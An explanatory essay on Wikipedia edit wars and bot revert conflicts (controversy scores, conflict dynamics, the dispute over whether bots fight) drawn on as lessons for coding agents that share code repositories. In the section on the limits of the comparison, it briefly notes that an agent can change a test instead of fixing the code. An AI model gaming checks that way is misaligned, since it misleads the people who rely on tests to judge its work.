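# Lessons from Wikipedia's edit wars and bot conflicts for AI agents that share code repositories

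## How Wikipedia pages and code repositories are changed

Wikipedia is an online encyclopedia that volunteers have written since 2001 and that almost anyone can edit. A code repository holds a software project's files and the history of their changes. In both, many people, often strangers, work on the same text and can undo each other's changes. Wikipedia's editors call a series of back-and-forth undoing an edit war, and programs that edit the encyclopedia automatically have got into similar loops. Coding agents, which are AI systems that read, change and test code with little step-by-step direction, have recently started working in repositories too. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September (Anthropic, 2026).

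Wikipedia's volunteers have had over twenty years to build rules and committees against destructive editing. Whether that experience is useful for AI agents depends a good deal on how changes are made, which differs between Wikipedia and code repositories.

### An edit on Wikipedia

Suppose a reader notices that an article gives the wrong opening year for a bridge. She clicks "Edit", corrects the year, briefly explains why and publishes. On an ordinary page, nobody has to approve the change, and the next visitor sees the new year. The old version stays in a page history that anyone can open.

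Other editors find out about changes quickly. Many keep a watchlist, which shows changes to the pages they follow, and a "recent changes" page lists edits across the whole site. Someone who disagrees with an edit can revert it by making a new edit that undoes all or part of it. Wikipedia's help page *Help:Reverting* describes several ways to do this. An editor can open an old version from the page's history and save it again, after a warning that this removes all later changes. The "undo" link removes one edit and tries to keep later ones, but fails if they overlap with the unwanted one. Administrators and editors with a special permission have a faster option called rollback, a link in the watchlist that removes all the latest consecutive edits by the page's last editor in one click, with no preview and no box for an explanation.

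A paragraph that took an hour to write takes a second to remove and about a second to put back, so two stubborn people can keep removing and restoring it for a long time. Restoring an old version also erases every edit made since, including good ones by other people, and the person reverting is responsible for saving those.

Some reverts are easy for software to find. Take three successive versions of a page:

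1. The bridge opened in 1932.
2. The bridge opened in 1934.
3. The bridge opened in 1932.

Version 3 is an identity revert because it returns the page to an exact earlier state. A program can detect identity reverts by computing a checksum, a short string derived from the full text, for each version and looking for repeats, usually among the previous 15 versions. If version 3 had been "The bridge opened to traffic in 1932", it would still have undone the change of year, but its checksum would not have matched that of any earlier version.

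Checksums miss some reverts, and *Research:Revert*, a reference page for people who study Wikipedia, gives two estimates of how many. Kittur and colleagues estimated in 2007 that checksums catch 94% of reverts. Flöck and colleagues compared the actual words in 2012 and found 12% more full reverts than checksums did, plus partial reverts, which checksums cannot detect. Many of the reverts that checksums do catch are not part of a fight. Kiesel and colleagues (2017) put only 11% of identity reverts in edit wars, and in 9% the editors were undoing their own work. Revert counts are therefore a poor measure of conflict, on Wikipedia or anywhere else. For coding agents, undercounting is probably the bigger worry, since an agent that rewrites another's function in its own way replaces the work without leaving a matching checksum. "Overwrite" is the broader term for replacing someone's contribution,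 whether or not the old text comes back exactly.

### A change in Git

Most software projects manage their repositories with Git, a version-control program, and many host them on GitHub. A developer who wants to fix a bug starts a branch, a separate line of changes that doesn't affect the main version. She edits files there and commits them, which records a snapshot with a message. When the fix is ready, she opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main version. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, colleagues can then comment on individual lines while automated tests run on the proposal.

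A proposed code change can be merged only after it meets any conditions the repository's administrators have set. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* gives the common conditions as one approving review and a pass on all required tests, and the merge button stays disabled until both are met. A project can also have no conditions.

Git combines changes without help when they fall on different lines or in different files. To do so it compares three texts, which *Merge-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models resolve conflicts, labels base, left and right: the common ancestor and the two versions that grew out of it. Trouble starts when both sides have altered the same place:

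```
base:   timeout = 30
left:   timeout = 60
right:  timeout = 10
```

This is a merge conflict, which is inconvenient but visible. Git has no rule for choosing 60 over 10, so it puts both versions into the file between marker lines and stops. A conflict also occurs when one person edits a file that another has deleted. According to GitHub's *Merge conflicts*, nobody can merge the pull request until someone has chosen the final text.

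Semantic conflicts are harder to notice. Here two changes merge without complaint and do not work together. *Detecção de Conflitos Semânticos com Testes Gerados por LLM* (2025), a Portuguese-language paper on finding such cases with generated tests, has an example in three lines. A function for tidying text contained only the middle line. One developer added the line above it and another, separately, the line below:

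```
normalizeWhiteSpace();
removeComments();
removeDuplicateWords();
```

The first developer's line, at the top, shrinks every run of spaces to a single space. The second developer's line, at the bottom, deletes any word that repeats the one before it. Given the input `HELLO__HELLO_WORLD`, where underscores stand for spaces, the first developer's branch outputs `HELLO_HELLO_WORLD`. In the merged program, the bottom line then deletes the second HELLO but leaves the space on either side of it, so the output is `HELLO__WORLD`, with a double space again. Git reports no conflict because the two additions are neither on the same line nor on neighbouring ones. *The Effect of Pointer Analysis on Semantic Conflict Detection* (2025) illustrates this with a similar pair of changes.

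Lira, Borba and colleagues (2025), in *RefFilter*, make the idea exact. Run the base, left, right and merged programs from the same starting point and write $V_B$, $V_L$, $V_R$ and $V_M$ for the value that some variable has at the end of each run. The changes interfere if, for example,

$$V_L \neq V_B \quad \text{and} \quad V_L \neq V_M,$$

meaning that the left branch changed the value and the merged program did not keep the result. The HELLO text meets this condition. The changes also interfere if base, left and right all end with different values, or if neither branch alters the value and the merged program alters it anyway. None of this mentions what the developers wanted, which is hard to pin down formally. The price is that the definition also covers merges whose combined effect everybody is happy with.

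*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) gives a cruder example, in which one change makes a function require an extra input while another adds a call to the function in its old form. The paper calls this a build conflict and reserves "semantic" for conflicts in code that compiles, but both kinds are semantic in the broader sense of changes that merge and then fail together. A compiler will usually catch the missing input, but catching the double space requires a suitable test run on the combined changes, since each branch can pass its own tests. A merge queue therefore tests each approved change on top of the latest main version and the changes waiting ahead of it (GitHub, *Managing a merge queue*).

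### The lost update

Merging works only if the software compares versions in the first place. Otherwise work can simply vanish. Nielsen and LaLiberte (1999), in *Editing the Web*, a note for the World Wide Web Consortium, described the problem with two writers, Ron and Shirley:

1. Ron and Shirley both open the same version of a document.
2. Ron saves his changes.
3. Shirley saves hers without having seen Ron's, and his are gone.

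This conflict involves no disagreement between Shirley and Ron. Nielsen and LaLiberte's remedy is to check the version at each save. The server tags each version, and Shirley's program sends back the tag of the version she started from. The server accepts her save only if that version is still current. Because Ron has saved since she started, she gets an error. She can then fetch his version and combine the two by hand, or overwrite his anyway.

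If she overwrites it now, she does so on purpose. A check at save time catches accidental overwrites but doesn't stop two people who have each read the other's version and want it gone. Edit wars consist of deliberate overwrites, so Wikipedia needed rules as well as software. Nielsen and LaLiberte were sceptical of rules and wrote that relying on social agreements "obviously doesn't scale very well". Wikipedia started two years later and has always relied heavily on rules.

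Git guards against lost updates between branches only for committed work, so it doesn't protect the uncommitted edits of two agents that share one folder on disk. *Maximize Git Efficiency with Parallel Agents and Worktrees* (Adron, 2026) describes one agent switching the whole folder to a different branch while the other is halfway through editing a file. The usual fix is a worktree, a second folder attached to the same repository, so that each agent has its own files and its own branch. This keeps the agents from disturbing each other's unfinished work, but their changes can still clash when somebody merges the branches.

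### Who makes the changes

Anyone who changes a Wikipedia page is an editor. Administrators are editors whom the community has given extra powers, such as blocking accounts from editing. They should not normally use those powers in disputes of their own. Under Wikipedia's edit warring policy, an editor who keeps restoring a preferred version of a page is edit warring, even if that version is correct. Administrators will usually block an editor who makes more than three reverts on one page within 24 hours. A bot is a program that edits from its own account by fixed rules. The person who runs it, called the bot operator, is responsible for what it does.

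A coding agent works on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. A principal resembles the operator of a Wikipedia bot, except that the operator can read the bot's rules before switching it on. A coding agent gets a goal and works out the steps itself, so its principal may not learn which files it changed until afterwards.

The number of principals also matters. If one developer runs ten agents and two of them clash, the developer can settle the matter. If ten developers each send an agent into the same repository, the agents may have incompatible instructions, and perhaps no developer has authority over the others. A single agent can also take requests from a whole team, an arrangement that Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* presents as the successor to one person working with one agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) compared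 giving each user a separate agent with having one agent serve everybody, in four simulated environments with everyday tasks. The group did worse with separate agents in all four.

Field data seldom show whether agents sharing a repository work for the same person or for different people. In the GitHub data that Xu and colleagues studied, 79.4% of agents' pull requests were open at the same time as another agent's in the same repository. The other agent was almost always a copy of the same product, but two copies may be working for people who have never met.

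Wikipedia is the closer match for agents with separate principals. Its editors are long-term peers with their own aims, and none is in charge of an article. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) identifies this as the situation agents currently handle badly. Agents cooperate well enough when one can treat another as a tool, with a defined request and answer, but much less well as equals with no clear hierarchy.

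### What limits the comparison

The largest difference between Wikipedia and code repositories is when changes are checked. Wikipedia usually publishes an edit before anyone reviews it, so readers see a bad edit until somebody removes it, and most of Wikipedia's rules cover conduct after an edit is live. Most shared repositories check changes first, so a bad change may take up reviewers' time without ever reaching users, and a rule against repeatedly undoing changes is less useful there. However, Wikipedia restricts editing on some pages, and some projects let developers write straight to the main version.

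Code can also be tested. If two agents disagree about whether a function works, they can often run it to find out, whereas no program can settle how an article should describe a disputed border. This should make some conflicts between agents easier to end than conflicts between editors, but only where someone has written the right test. Tests don't help when agents disagree about what the software should do. They are also files in the repository, so an agent can change the test instead of the code.

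A changed function can break every file that calls it, whereas a wrong sentence in one Wikipedia article seldom breaks another article. Once other code depends on a change, reverting it may also do more harm than leaving it in.

Under Wikipedia's edit warring policy, administrators block editors to deter edit warring as well as to prevent it. Deterrence depends on memory, and a person blocked for a day will probably remember the block. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, each session starts with a fresh context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time. Knowledge carries over through written notes, which the agent treats as context and not as enforced settings. To rule out an action whatever the agent decides, the user has to install a separate check that runs before the action. A block would keep such an agent out for a day just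 as it does a person, but the next session would start with no knowledge of the block unless somebody had recorded it in the notes.

Wikipedia counts reverts per person, however many accounts the person uses, and this works tolerably well because people are hard to copy. But one principal, the person or organization an agent acts for, can start fifty copies of an agent in a minute. A limit on each copy would then restrict the principal very little, and a limit on the principal requires knowing who the principal is. Copies of one model may also miss the same errors, in which case a second agent's agreement is weaker evidence than a second editor's.

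These differences don't rule out learning from Wikipedia, but a rule that worked there may not work in repositories. Which of Wikipedia's institutions reduced destructive conflict, and would they do the same for agents?

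## How edit wars between people grow and end

Researchers need a way to find edit wars among millions of articles before they can test whether a rule reduced them. Ranking articles by their number of reverts can put them in the wrong order. Sumi, Yasseri and colleagues (2011), in *Edit wars in Wikipedia*, found about 1,750 identity reverts in the history of the article on Benjamin Franklin and about 1,150 in that of "Israel and the apartheid analogy". Yet it is clear from reading the two histories that the Franklin article developed peacefully and the other did not. Popular articles attract vandals, who insert insults or nonsense, and every repair counts as a revert.

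### The controversy measure

Sumi and colleagues got round this by looking for mutual reverts, where each of two editors has at some point reverted the other. Restricting the count in this way removed much of the Franklin article's total and little of the disputed article's. They then combined the mutual reverts into a score:

$$M = E \times \sum_{\substack{\text{mutually reverting pairs,}\\ \text{except the top pair}}} \min(N^d, N^r)$$

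Here $N^r$ is the number of edits the reverting editor has made to the article, $N^d$ is the number the reverted editor has made to it, and $E$ is the number of editors who have taken part in mutual reverts.

Taking the smaller of the two edit counts keeps vandalism from dominating the score. Vandals seldom make many edits before somebody bans them, so a pair that includes a vandal adds only a point or two, even if the other editor has made thousands of edits. A pair of editors with hundreds of edits each adds hundreds of points. *Global Patterns of Knowledge* (2025), which covers more than 150 language editions, gives this method some support. It found that people who had made more edits were more likely to be reverted on conspiracy theories and other controversial subjects, but less likely to be reverted on cooking and science.

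Sumi and colleagues include the factor $E$ because a fight among many people is worse than a fight among a few: "the larger the armies, the larger the war". They leave out the top pair so that a personal feud between two people doesn't make an article look controversial.

Suppose that five editors have fought over an article:

| Mutually reverting pair | Edits to the article | Smaller count |
|---|---|---|
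| Ana and Ben | 400 and 250 | 250 (top pair, left out) |
| Ana and Chloe | 400 and 90 | 90 |
| Ben and Dev | 250 and 60 | 60 |
| Chloe and Eve | 90 and 2 | 2 |

The remaining counts add up to 152, so $M = 5 \times 152 = 760$. If only Ana and Ben had fought, $M$ would be zero however long they continued. Now suppose ten vandals also each make an edit, Ana reverts it, the vandal reverts her repair, and Ana reverts the vandal again. The vandals add only 20 to the sum, but $E$ rises from 5 to 15 and $M$ becomes $15 \times 172 = 2{,}580$. Multiplying by $E$ therefore restores some of the effect of vandalism that using the smaller edit count was meant to remove.

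Sumi and colleagues checked the score, $M$, by drawing 30 articles at each of several values and judging them by hand. They judged 8 of the 30 controversial at $M = 50$, 18 at 1,000 and 29 at 5,600. They set the threshold at 1,000, so many articles just above it aren't really disputed. They also compared $M$ with cruder measures, using the 30 highest-ranked articles in each of five languages. $M$ identified controversial articles correctly 95% of the time, against 92% for a plain count of mutual reverts, 85% for all reverts and 61% for all edits. In English, the plain count of mutual reverts did slightly better than $M$.

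Most of the benefit, then, comes from requiring reverts to be mutual. That requirement should carry over to code repositories more easily than the edit-count weights. An agent's edit count is a poor measure of its experience, since its principal can replace it with fresh copies at any time.

People need to check any such detector by reading the cases it flags. In *Contested Citations*, Yang, Costas and colleagues (2025) searched for disputes over scientific sources, which they defined as at least two editors adding or removing the same publication at least three times within seven days. Of the first 100 cases they inspected, only 33 were genuine, mainly because the database of citation changes contained errors. After they compared the article texts and removed the false records, 88 of another 100 were genuine.

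### Three patterns of dispute

In *Dynamics of Conflicts in Wikipedia* (2012), Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues applied the measure to English Wikipedia as of January 2010 and concluded that close to 99% of articles develop smoothly. Of 3.2 million articles, about 12,000 scored above 1,000 and fewer than 100 scored above a million.

The 99% figure is high largely because it includes many articles that hardly anyone edits. When the researchers excluded articles with fewer than 100 edits or 1,000 characters, about 223,000 remained, and 12,000 is roughly one in twenty of those. That share is probably the better comparison for a repository in which many agents work on the same files. The figures also date from 2010, and participation has changed since then. In *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*, Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) found that participation in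 Wikipedia's discussion and governance pages has declined relative to article editing, with a shrinking core of editors doing more of that work. The 2010 data can't be used to tell whether this has made edit wars rarer or more common.

Yasseri and colleagues traced how disputes develop by plotting $M$ against the number of edits an article had received. $M$ almost never falls, so the curve rises steeply during an edit war and stays flat during peaceful periods.

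In the first pattern, a single war ends in consensus. The score rises slowly, then faster, then levels off and stays level, as it did for the article on the Muhammad cartoons in the Danish newspaper *Jyllands-Posten*. In the second, wars alternate with periods of calm, as in the article about Iran. In a sample of 44 articles on settled concepts and facts, chosen to show how often wars return without outside events, an average of about 1,300 edits separated one war from the next. In the third pattern, the score keeps rising and editors never reach even a brief consensus, as with "Anarchism" and "Barack Obama".

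Most disputed articles either reached consensus or stayed at war, and relatively few alternated between war and calm. Every article with an $M$ score above a million was in an endless war. This is partly because $M$ accumulates, so an article's score stops rising when its war ends.

In many articles, a few people did most of the fighting. The five pairs who reverted each other most accounted for more than half of the score for long periods. In the endless wars, however, new people kept replacing those who left.

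Yasseri and colleagues also read discussion pages and, without counting outcomes, formed the impression that debates rarely ended on the merits. Usually an outsider stepped in, one side clearly outnumbered the other, or people got tired. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025), a guide to studying neutrality on the site, gives a more optimistic account, in which articles become more moderate as they receive more edits. Slanted articles attract opponents, the most biased contributors drop out, and others tone down their edits. The two accounts may well describe some of the same departures, since an editor who gives up from exhaustion has also dropped out.

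### Following wars revert by revert

The controversy measure gives one number for a whole article. Chhabra, Kaur and Iyengar (2020) studied individual wars in *Dynamics of Edit War Sequences in Wikipedia*. They took the 1,208 articles on Wikipedia's own list of controversial subjects and extracted every unbroken run of two or more reverts, which gave 96,734 sequences. This is a broad definition of an edit war, since nearly half the sequences had just two reverts, where one editor undid a change and somebody put it back. Only about 1,300 were as long as ten.

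The longest, on the article about Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the first president of Turkey, had 105. In April 2008 someone replaced the entire article with a short text attacking him. ClueBot, a bot that removes vandalism, restored the original, and the attacker reverted ClueBot several times. Others joined both sides until 20 accounts were taking part. For two days the page alternated between about 90,000 bytes and about 4,000, but the original article survived.

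In the simplest wars, each revert undoes only the previous edit, so whoever reverts last wins. The first reverter's version survives if the number of reverts is odd, and otherwise the disputed change does. Chhabra and colleagues examined 33,142 such sequences and found that the first reverter's version survived in 58.7% of them. They trained a classifier to predict the outcome from information available near the start, such as which side had made more edits, whether the change added or removed text, how opinionated the wording was, and whether it contained swear words.

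The classifier was right 66% of the time. Always guessing that the first revert would stand would have been right almost 59% of the time, so the early signs helped only a little. The classifier correctly identified 81% of the cases in which the first revert stood, but only 42% of those in which the disputed change survived. It was probably detecting vandalism in some cases, since swear words appeared in the added text in about 11% of the wars where the first revert stood and under 3% of the others. Chhabra and colleagues suggest that such predictions could alert administrators early. At this accuracy, an alert might justify looking at a page, but hardly acting automatically.

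Relative experience affects whether people fight back. *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (Yasseri, 2024) describes recurring patterns among about 4.7 million reverts from Wikipedia's first ten years. When one editor repeatedly reverts another who doesn't retaliate, the attacker is usually the more experienced editor. Retaliation, with neither side giving way, is more typical between editors of similar experience, and it comes faster than chance would predict. Sometimes a third, much more experienced editor steps in and reverts the attacker. Agents of equal standing may be prone to the same standoffs, since Anthropic reports that agents cooperate poorly without a clear hierarchy, but reverts between people can't establish that.

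### Pages that stay in conflict for months

In *Conflict and Computation on Wikipedia*, Simon DeDeo (2015) examined whether conflict on a page depends on the page's earlier edits. He took 62 of the most-edited pages and reduced each history to a string of letters, with R for a revert and C for any other edit. He then described each string with a hidden Markov model, which treats the page as being in one of several hidden states at each edit. Each state has its own probability of producing an R and its own probabilities of moving to the other states at the next edit. An algorithm searches for the probabilities that best fit the string.

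On these pages the hidden states formed two clusters. A page moved often between states in the same cluster and very rarely from one cluster to the other. DeDeo measured how firmly a page was held with the relaxation time,

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\lambda_2},$$

where $\lambda_2$ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of transition probabilities. For a model with just two states and a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving either at each edit, $\lambda_2 = 1 - 0.001 - 0.001 = 0.998$ and $\tau = 500$ edits. For the real pages the median was 287 edits and the average 698. When DeDeo scrambled the links between the states, the median fell to 12.

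A page stayed in one cluster for 1,201 edits or 190 days on average. Stays were longer in the high-conflict cluster (207 days) than in the calmer one (149 days). Reverts were about 2.5 times as frequent in the high-conflict cluster, and editing was usually faster. The page on George W. Bush received 45,448 edits and switched clusters only 16 times. DeDeo's method always divides the states into two clusters, so the finding is how long pages stay in each, not that there are two.

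Long runs of consecutive reverts, the usual mark of an edit war, were more typical of the calmer cluster. In the high-conflict cluster, C and R tended to alternate, with one person changing the page and another rejecting the change. Only some of this was vandalism and its repair. In one stretch of 80 edits to Hillary Clinton's page in February 2007, DeDeo counted twelve such rejections. Six removed vandalism, five removed material from a single editor who seemed to be acting in good faith, and one was unclear.

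DeDeo then checked whether three possible causes occurred around the time of the switches. The first was page protection, which is when an administrator restricts who may edit. The second was the presence of a troublesome user, meaning someone administrators had blocked unusually often for their number of edits. The third was a burst of news coverage.

| Possible trigger | Share of switches with the trigger nearby | Share expected by chance |
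|---|---|---|
| Change in page protection | 9.8% | 2.5% |
| Troublesome user making the most edits (switches to high conflict only) | 29.9% | 29.3% |
| Burst of news coverage | 10.6% | 9.2% |

Only changes in page protection were clearly linked to switches. Even so, just 136 of the 1,545 changes (8.8%) came within ten edits of a switch, compared with an expected 35. When a restriction coincided with a switch, the page moved towards calm 80% of the time. DeDeo estimates that protection can reliably explain at most about 11% of switches.

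### What this says about enforcement

DeDeo's data can't show that administrators' actions are ineffective. Administrators protect pages that are already in trouble, so the effect of protection is mixed up with the reason for it. This could bias the results in either direction. Many edit wars end by themselves, so protection may seem to have ended a war that would have ended anyway. But if an administrator stops a quarrel before it turns into a lasting conflict, the page never switches, and the action seems to have had no effect.

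DeDeo's 1,545 events include the lifting of restrictions, which nobody expects to calm a page, so 8.8% isn't a success rate for locking. DeDeo also measured closeness in edits rather than time, so a week of quiet under a complete lock barely counts, because the page gets almost no edits. Most of the restrictions were milder and shut out only new and unregistered users. The study didn't test blocks on individual editors as a remedy, or Wikipedia's three-revert rule.

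The result counts against the stronger claim that restricting who may edit will usually end a long-running conflict. Restrictions seldom ended the conflict on these 62 pages, and roughly nine in ten switches happened with no change in protection around the same time.

### Newcomers and outside events

If administrators and troublesome users explain so few of the switches, something else must keep conflicts going. The steady arrival of new editors is the best-supported explanation, though much of the support comes from a mathematical model.

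Török, Iñiguez and colleagues (2012), in *Opinions, Conflicts and Consensus*, gave each simulated editor an opinion $x$ between 0 and 1 and gave the article a position $A$ on the same scale. An editor who finds the article too far from their own view changes it. Otherwise the article gradually changes the editor:

$$A \to A + \mu(x - A) \quad \text{if } |x - A| > \epsilon,$$
$$x \to x + \mu(A - x) \quad \text{otherwise.}$$

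The tolerance $\epsilon$ is how much disagreement an editor will accept, and $\mu$ is the fraction of the gap closed at each step. Suppose the article is at 0.5, with $\epsilon = 0.42$ and $\mu = 0.1$. An editor at 0 moves it to 0.45 and then to 0.405, which is close enough to accept. But an editor at 1 is now further from the article than before and starts pushing it back. Editors with similar views also influence one another directly.

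With a fixed group of editors, the model always reaches consensus eventually, although this can take an astronomically long time. Conflict becomes permanent roughly when newcomers with random opinions replace editors faster than the group can settle its existing disputes. In the simulations in *Modeling Social Dynamics in a Collaborative Environment* (Iñiguez, Török and colleagues, 2014), raising the probability of replacing an editor at each step from 0.001 to 0.003 turned mostly peaceful articles into battlegrounds. With suitable settings, the model also reproduced all three patterns found on Wikipedia. That makes turnover a plausible cause, but the researchers tuned the settings to fit, and nobody can directly observe real editors' opinions or tolerance.

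DeDeo's data may still be consistent with this, even though turnover was no higher than usual when pages switched between peace and war, because turnover was always very high. Around a switch, only about 20% of the people who appeared in one hundred edits appeared again in the next hundred, compared with about 18% at an arbitrary point. DeDeo suggests, but does not test, that turnover this high could keep a page permanently close to the boundary between peace and war, where a small disturbance pushes it across.

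The evidence on outside events is more mixed. Yasseri and colleagues attribute many disputes to news about an article's subject, such as Michael Jackson's acquittal in 2005 and death in 2009. Iñiguez and colleagues link endless wars to subjects on which new events keep occurring. Yet DeDeo found that Jackson's death did not coincide with a switch on his page, and that unusual news coverage could account for less than 2% of all switches. These findings are compatible if news sets off bursts of reverts without often changing the pattern of editing on a page for months. The 44 articles on settled facts kept having wars without any news to provoke them.

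In simulations that Yasseri describes, banning editors with extreme, inflexible opinions delayed consensus, whereas slowing the arrival of new editors stabilised the article. Consensus forms in the model because editors who can tolerate the article gradually shift their views towards it. A coding agent that starts each session afresh may be close to the worst case, because it loses any such shift and returns as a newcomer with its principal's original instructions. If the model is any guide, making every new session read a written record of settled decisions would give a repository some of the stability that a steady group of editors gives an article.

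## What happened when Wikipedia's bots reverted one another

Edit wars between people often end because somebody gets tired or gives way. A bot, however, keeps applying its rules until its operator changes them or someone switches it off, so two bots with incompatible rules could undo each other's edits for as long as both keep running. Two groups of researchers have tried to measure how often this happened on Wikipedia. They used much the same edit records but reached nearly opposite conclusions, mainly because they disagreed about what it means when one bot reverts another.

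### The evidence that bots fight

Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017), in *Even good bots fight*, studied 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. They collected accounts whose names contained some spelling of "bot", added accounts that Wikipedia listed as active bots, and checked all 6,627 candidates, of which 1,549 were bots. They then extracted every identity revert of one bot by another.

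Over the ten years, bots on English Wikipedia reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, while human editors reverted other humans an average of 3 times. The average for bots was 24 on German Wikipedia and 185 on Portuguese Wikipedia. The BBC and *Wired* covered the study, and stories about robot wars on Wikipedia spread.

The averages mostly reflect how much bots edit. In most editions, fewer than one editor in a thousand was a bot, but bots made a significant share of all edits. Tsvetkova and colleagues note that bots' higher average doesn't mean they are more prone to conflict than people, since reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's. The gap between the German and Portuguese editions also disappears after adjusting for how many edits each edition's bots made.

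Their better evidence concerns the pattern of reverts between two particular bots. For bots $i$ and $j$, let $r_i$ be the number of times $i$ reverted $j$, and $r_j$ the number of times $j$ reverted $i$. Then

$$\text{imbalance} = \frac{|r_i - r_j|}{r_i + r_j}, \qquad \text{reciprocity} = \frac{\text{turns}}{r_i + r_j - 1},$$

where a turn occurs whenever the next revert comes from the other bot. If two bots alternate for six reverts, their imbalance is 0 and their reciprocity is 5/5, or 1. If one bot makes five reverts in a row and the other then makes one, the imbalance is 4/6 and the reciprocity only 1/5.

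Pairs of bots tended to revert each other back and forth in roughly equal numbers, sometimes for years, whereas reverts between two people were more often one-sided. Bots were also slower, with a typical gap of about a month between reverts, while people's gaps clustered around two minutes, a day and a year. Tsvetkova and colleagues suggest that bots are slower because they work through articles in bulk, while people watch a few chosen pages, and because Wikipedia limits how fast bots may edit.

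"Even Good Bots Fight" concluded that well-meaning bots can end up in "continuous disagreement", probably because volunteers create them individually and have no formal way to coordinate with other bots' owners. Most of the reverts came from bots that maintained links between language editions. The articles where bots reverted one another most, such as those on Niels Bohr, Uzbekistan and Arnold Schwarzenegger, tended to be the same across languages.

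Aaron Halfaker, a researcher at the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, criticized the study for not examining individual reverts to see what the bots were doing. His review appeared in *Wikipedia bots fight* (Halfaker, Konieczny and Bayer, 2017). He also disputed what Taha Yasseri, one of the study's authors, had told reporters, that bots come into conflict because nobody supervises them centrally. English Wikipedia and many other editions have groups that approve bots before they run.

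### Redirect repair, a false alarm

Geiger and Halfaker then repeated the study in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2017). They began with examples that the original researchers had given to journalists. In one, Xqbot and DarknessBot appeared to be fighting over the title of an article about relations between Japan and the United States.

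The explanation involves redirects, which are pages that forward readers to an article under a different title. Someone who looks up "Obama", for example, arrives at "Barack Obama". When an editor renames an article, existing redirects still point to the old title, which is now a redirect itself, so readers have to pass through two redirects to reach the article. The repair is mechanical. If A points to B and B points to C, a bot changes A to point to C. Several bots do this, and it doesn't matter which one makes the change first.

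In this case, editors kept changing their minds about the dash between "Japan" and "United States". The redirect was the article's original title, which had a hyphen.

| When | What editors and bots did | Where the redirect pointed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | An editor replaced the hyphen in the article's title with a longer dash | Title with an unspaced dash |
| February 2009 | A second editor put spaces around the dash, and Xqbot repaired the redirect within five hours | Title with a spaced dash |
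| Seven months later | A third editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot repaired the redirect | Title with an unspaced dash |

DarknessBot's edit returned the redirect to its exact state before Xqbot's edit, so software recorded one bot reverting another. However, the two bots had the same purpose and ran the same code, from a shared library for writing Wikipedia bots. If Xqbot had processed the article's last rename first, it would have made the identical edit and reverted itself. The only possible disagreement was between the editors who renamed the article, who acted months apart and cited a style guide that had probably changed in the meantime. That last rename alone produced 25 reverts between bots within a few minutes, because the article had 25 redirects to repair.

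Bots that add and remove notices produce the same false alarm. One bot adds a notice when an administrator locks a page, and another removes it when the lock expires. The time between the two edits is most often 7 or 30 days, the usual lengths of a lock. Outside the articles, English Wikipedia has a page where bots report suspected vandals and other bots remove the reports that administrators have handled. Geiger and Halfaker counted 54,946 reverts between bots on that page alone.

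### How many of the reverts were conflicts

Geiger and Halfaker gathered 924,945 reverts between bots from seven language editions, covering January 2001 to December 2016. Of these, 561,936 were on articles. In 93.9% of the article reverts, the bots had no further exchange on that page. The median revert undid an edit that was 62 days old.

This seems to contradict the finding that bots reciprocate more than people do, probably because Tsvetkova and colleagues combined each pair's reverts across all articles, while Geiger and Halfaker looked at each page separately. Suppose Xqbot and DarknessBot take turns correcting each other's old redirects on six different pages. Their combined reciprocity is 1, the highest possible score, even though each page has only one revert and neither bot has undone the other's revert.

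To find out what the bots were doing, Geiger and Halfaker used edit summaries, the short explanations that Wikipedia's rules require bots to leave with their edits. They classified the reverts in four steps:

1. Find a group of reverts with similar summaries and read enough of them to understand the work.
2. Write a text pattern that matches the whole group.
3. Check a random sample of the matches, and narrow the pattern if it catches anything else.
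4. Repeat with the reverts that remain.

The researchers revised an early pattern for identifying language-link work because it also matched edits that only mentioned a link within the same language edition. They ended up with more than 60 patterns. Redirect repair and language-link maintenance together accounted for 95.8% of all reverts between bots on articles.

Geiger and Halfaker's cautious estimate counts three groups as possible conflict: fights they had identified, reverts whose summaries contained the word "revert", and everything they couldn't classify. These groups made up 3.5% of the reverts, so they put genuine conflict at no more than 4%. They narrowed the data further to make a best estimate.

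| Reverts between bots on articles | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 561,936 |
| Same two bots with more than one revert on the page | 33,832 |
| Of those, made within 180 days of the edit they undid | 30,642 |
| Of those, not classified as routine work | 3,007 |

The last number is about 0.5% of the total. In each of the seven editions, at most 1% of bots' edits to articles were reverts of another bot. Even if 4% of those reverts were genuine conflict, they would make up no more than one in 2,500 of the bots' edits to articles.

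The best estimate depends heavily on the filter based on edit summaries, which removed about nine-tenths of the reverts that had passed the other two filters. An operator writes a bot's summaries in advance, so they describe what the bot is supposed to do, and they rarely explain why. One record in the data that Geiger and Halfaker published shows MerlIwBot removing a link to the Armenian edition from a French article, four days after Luckas-bot had added it. The summary records the removal but not whether the link had gone out of date or the two bots had different rules about it, and the classification counts both cases as upkeep. Language links account for more than half of the 30,642 reverts in the table, so the number of conflicts would rise noticeably if even a tenth of those reverts came from bots with different rules.

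Requiring more than one revert on the same page also excludes conflicts in which one bot undoes another's work across many pages, once on each. Geiger and Halfaker found such a case in the edit summaries. One bot had added unwanted notices in bulk before an administrator blocked it, and another bot was removing them. On English Wikipedia, they identified about 3,400 of the 244,793 article reverts between bots (1.39%) as part of fights, but only 1,722 of those passed the filters. The 3,400 alone are 0.6% of the article reverts between bots in all seven editions, so the estimate of 0.5% is slightly too low even by their own classification.

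The two researchers probably missed more conflicts in other languages. Of the identified fights that passed the filters, ten were on German Wikipedia and the rest were on English Wikipedia, the edition both researchers knew best. Both were also long-standing Wikipedia volunteers, and Halfaker worked for its host, so they had some interest in showing that Wikipedia manages its bots well, but they published their code, data and samples for others to check. The share of conflict could well be two or three times their best estimate, but the classification would have to be very wrong for fighting to have been widespread.

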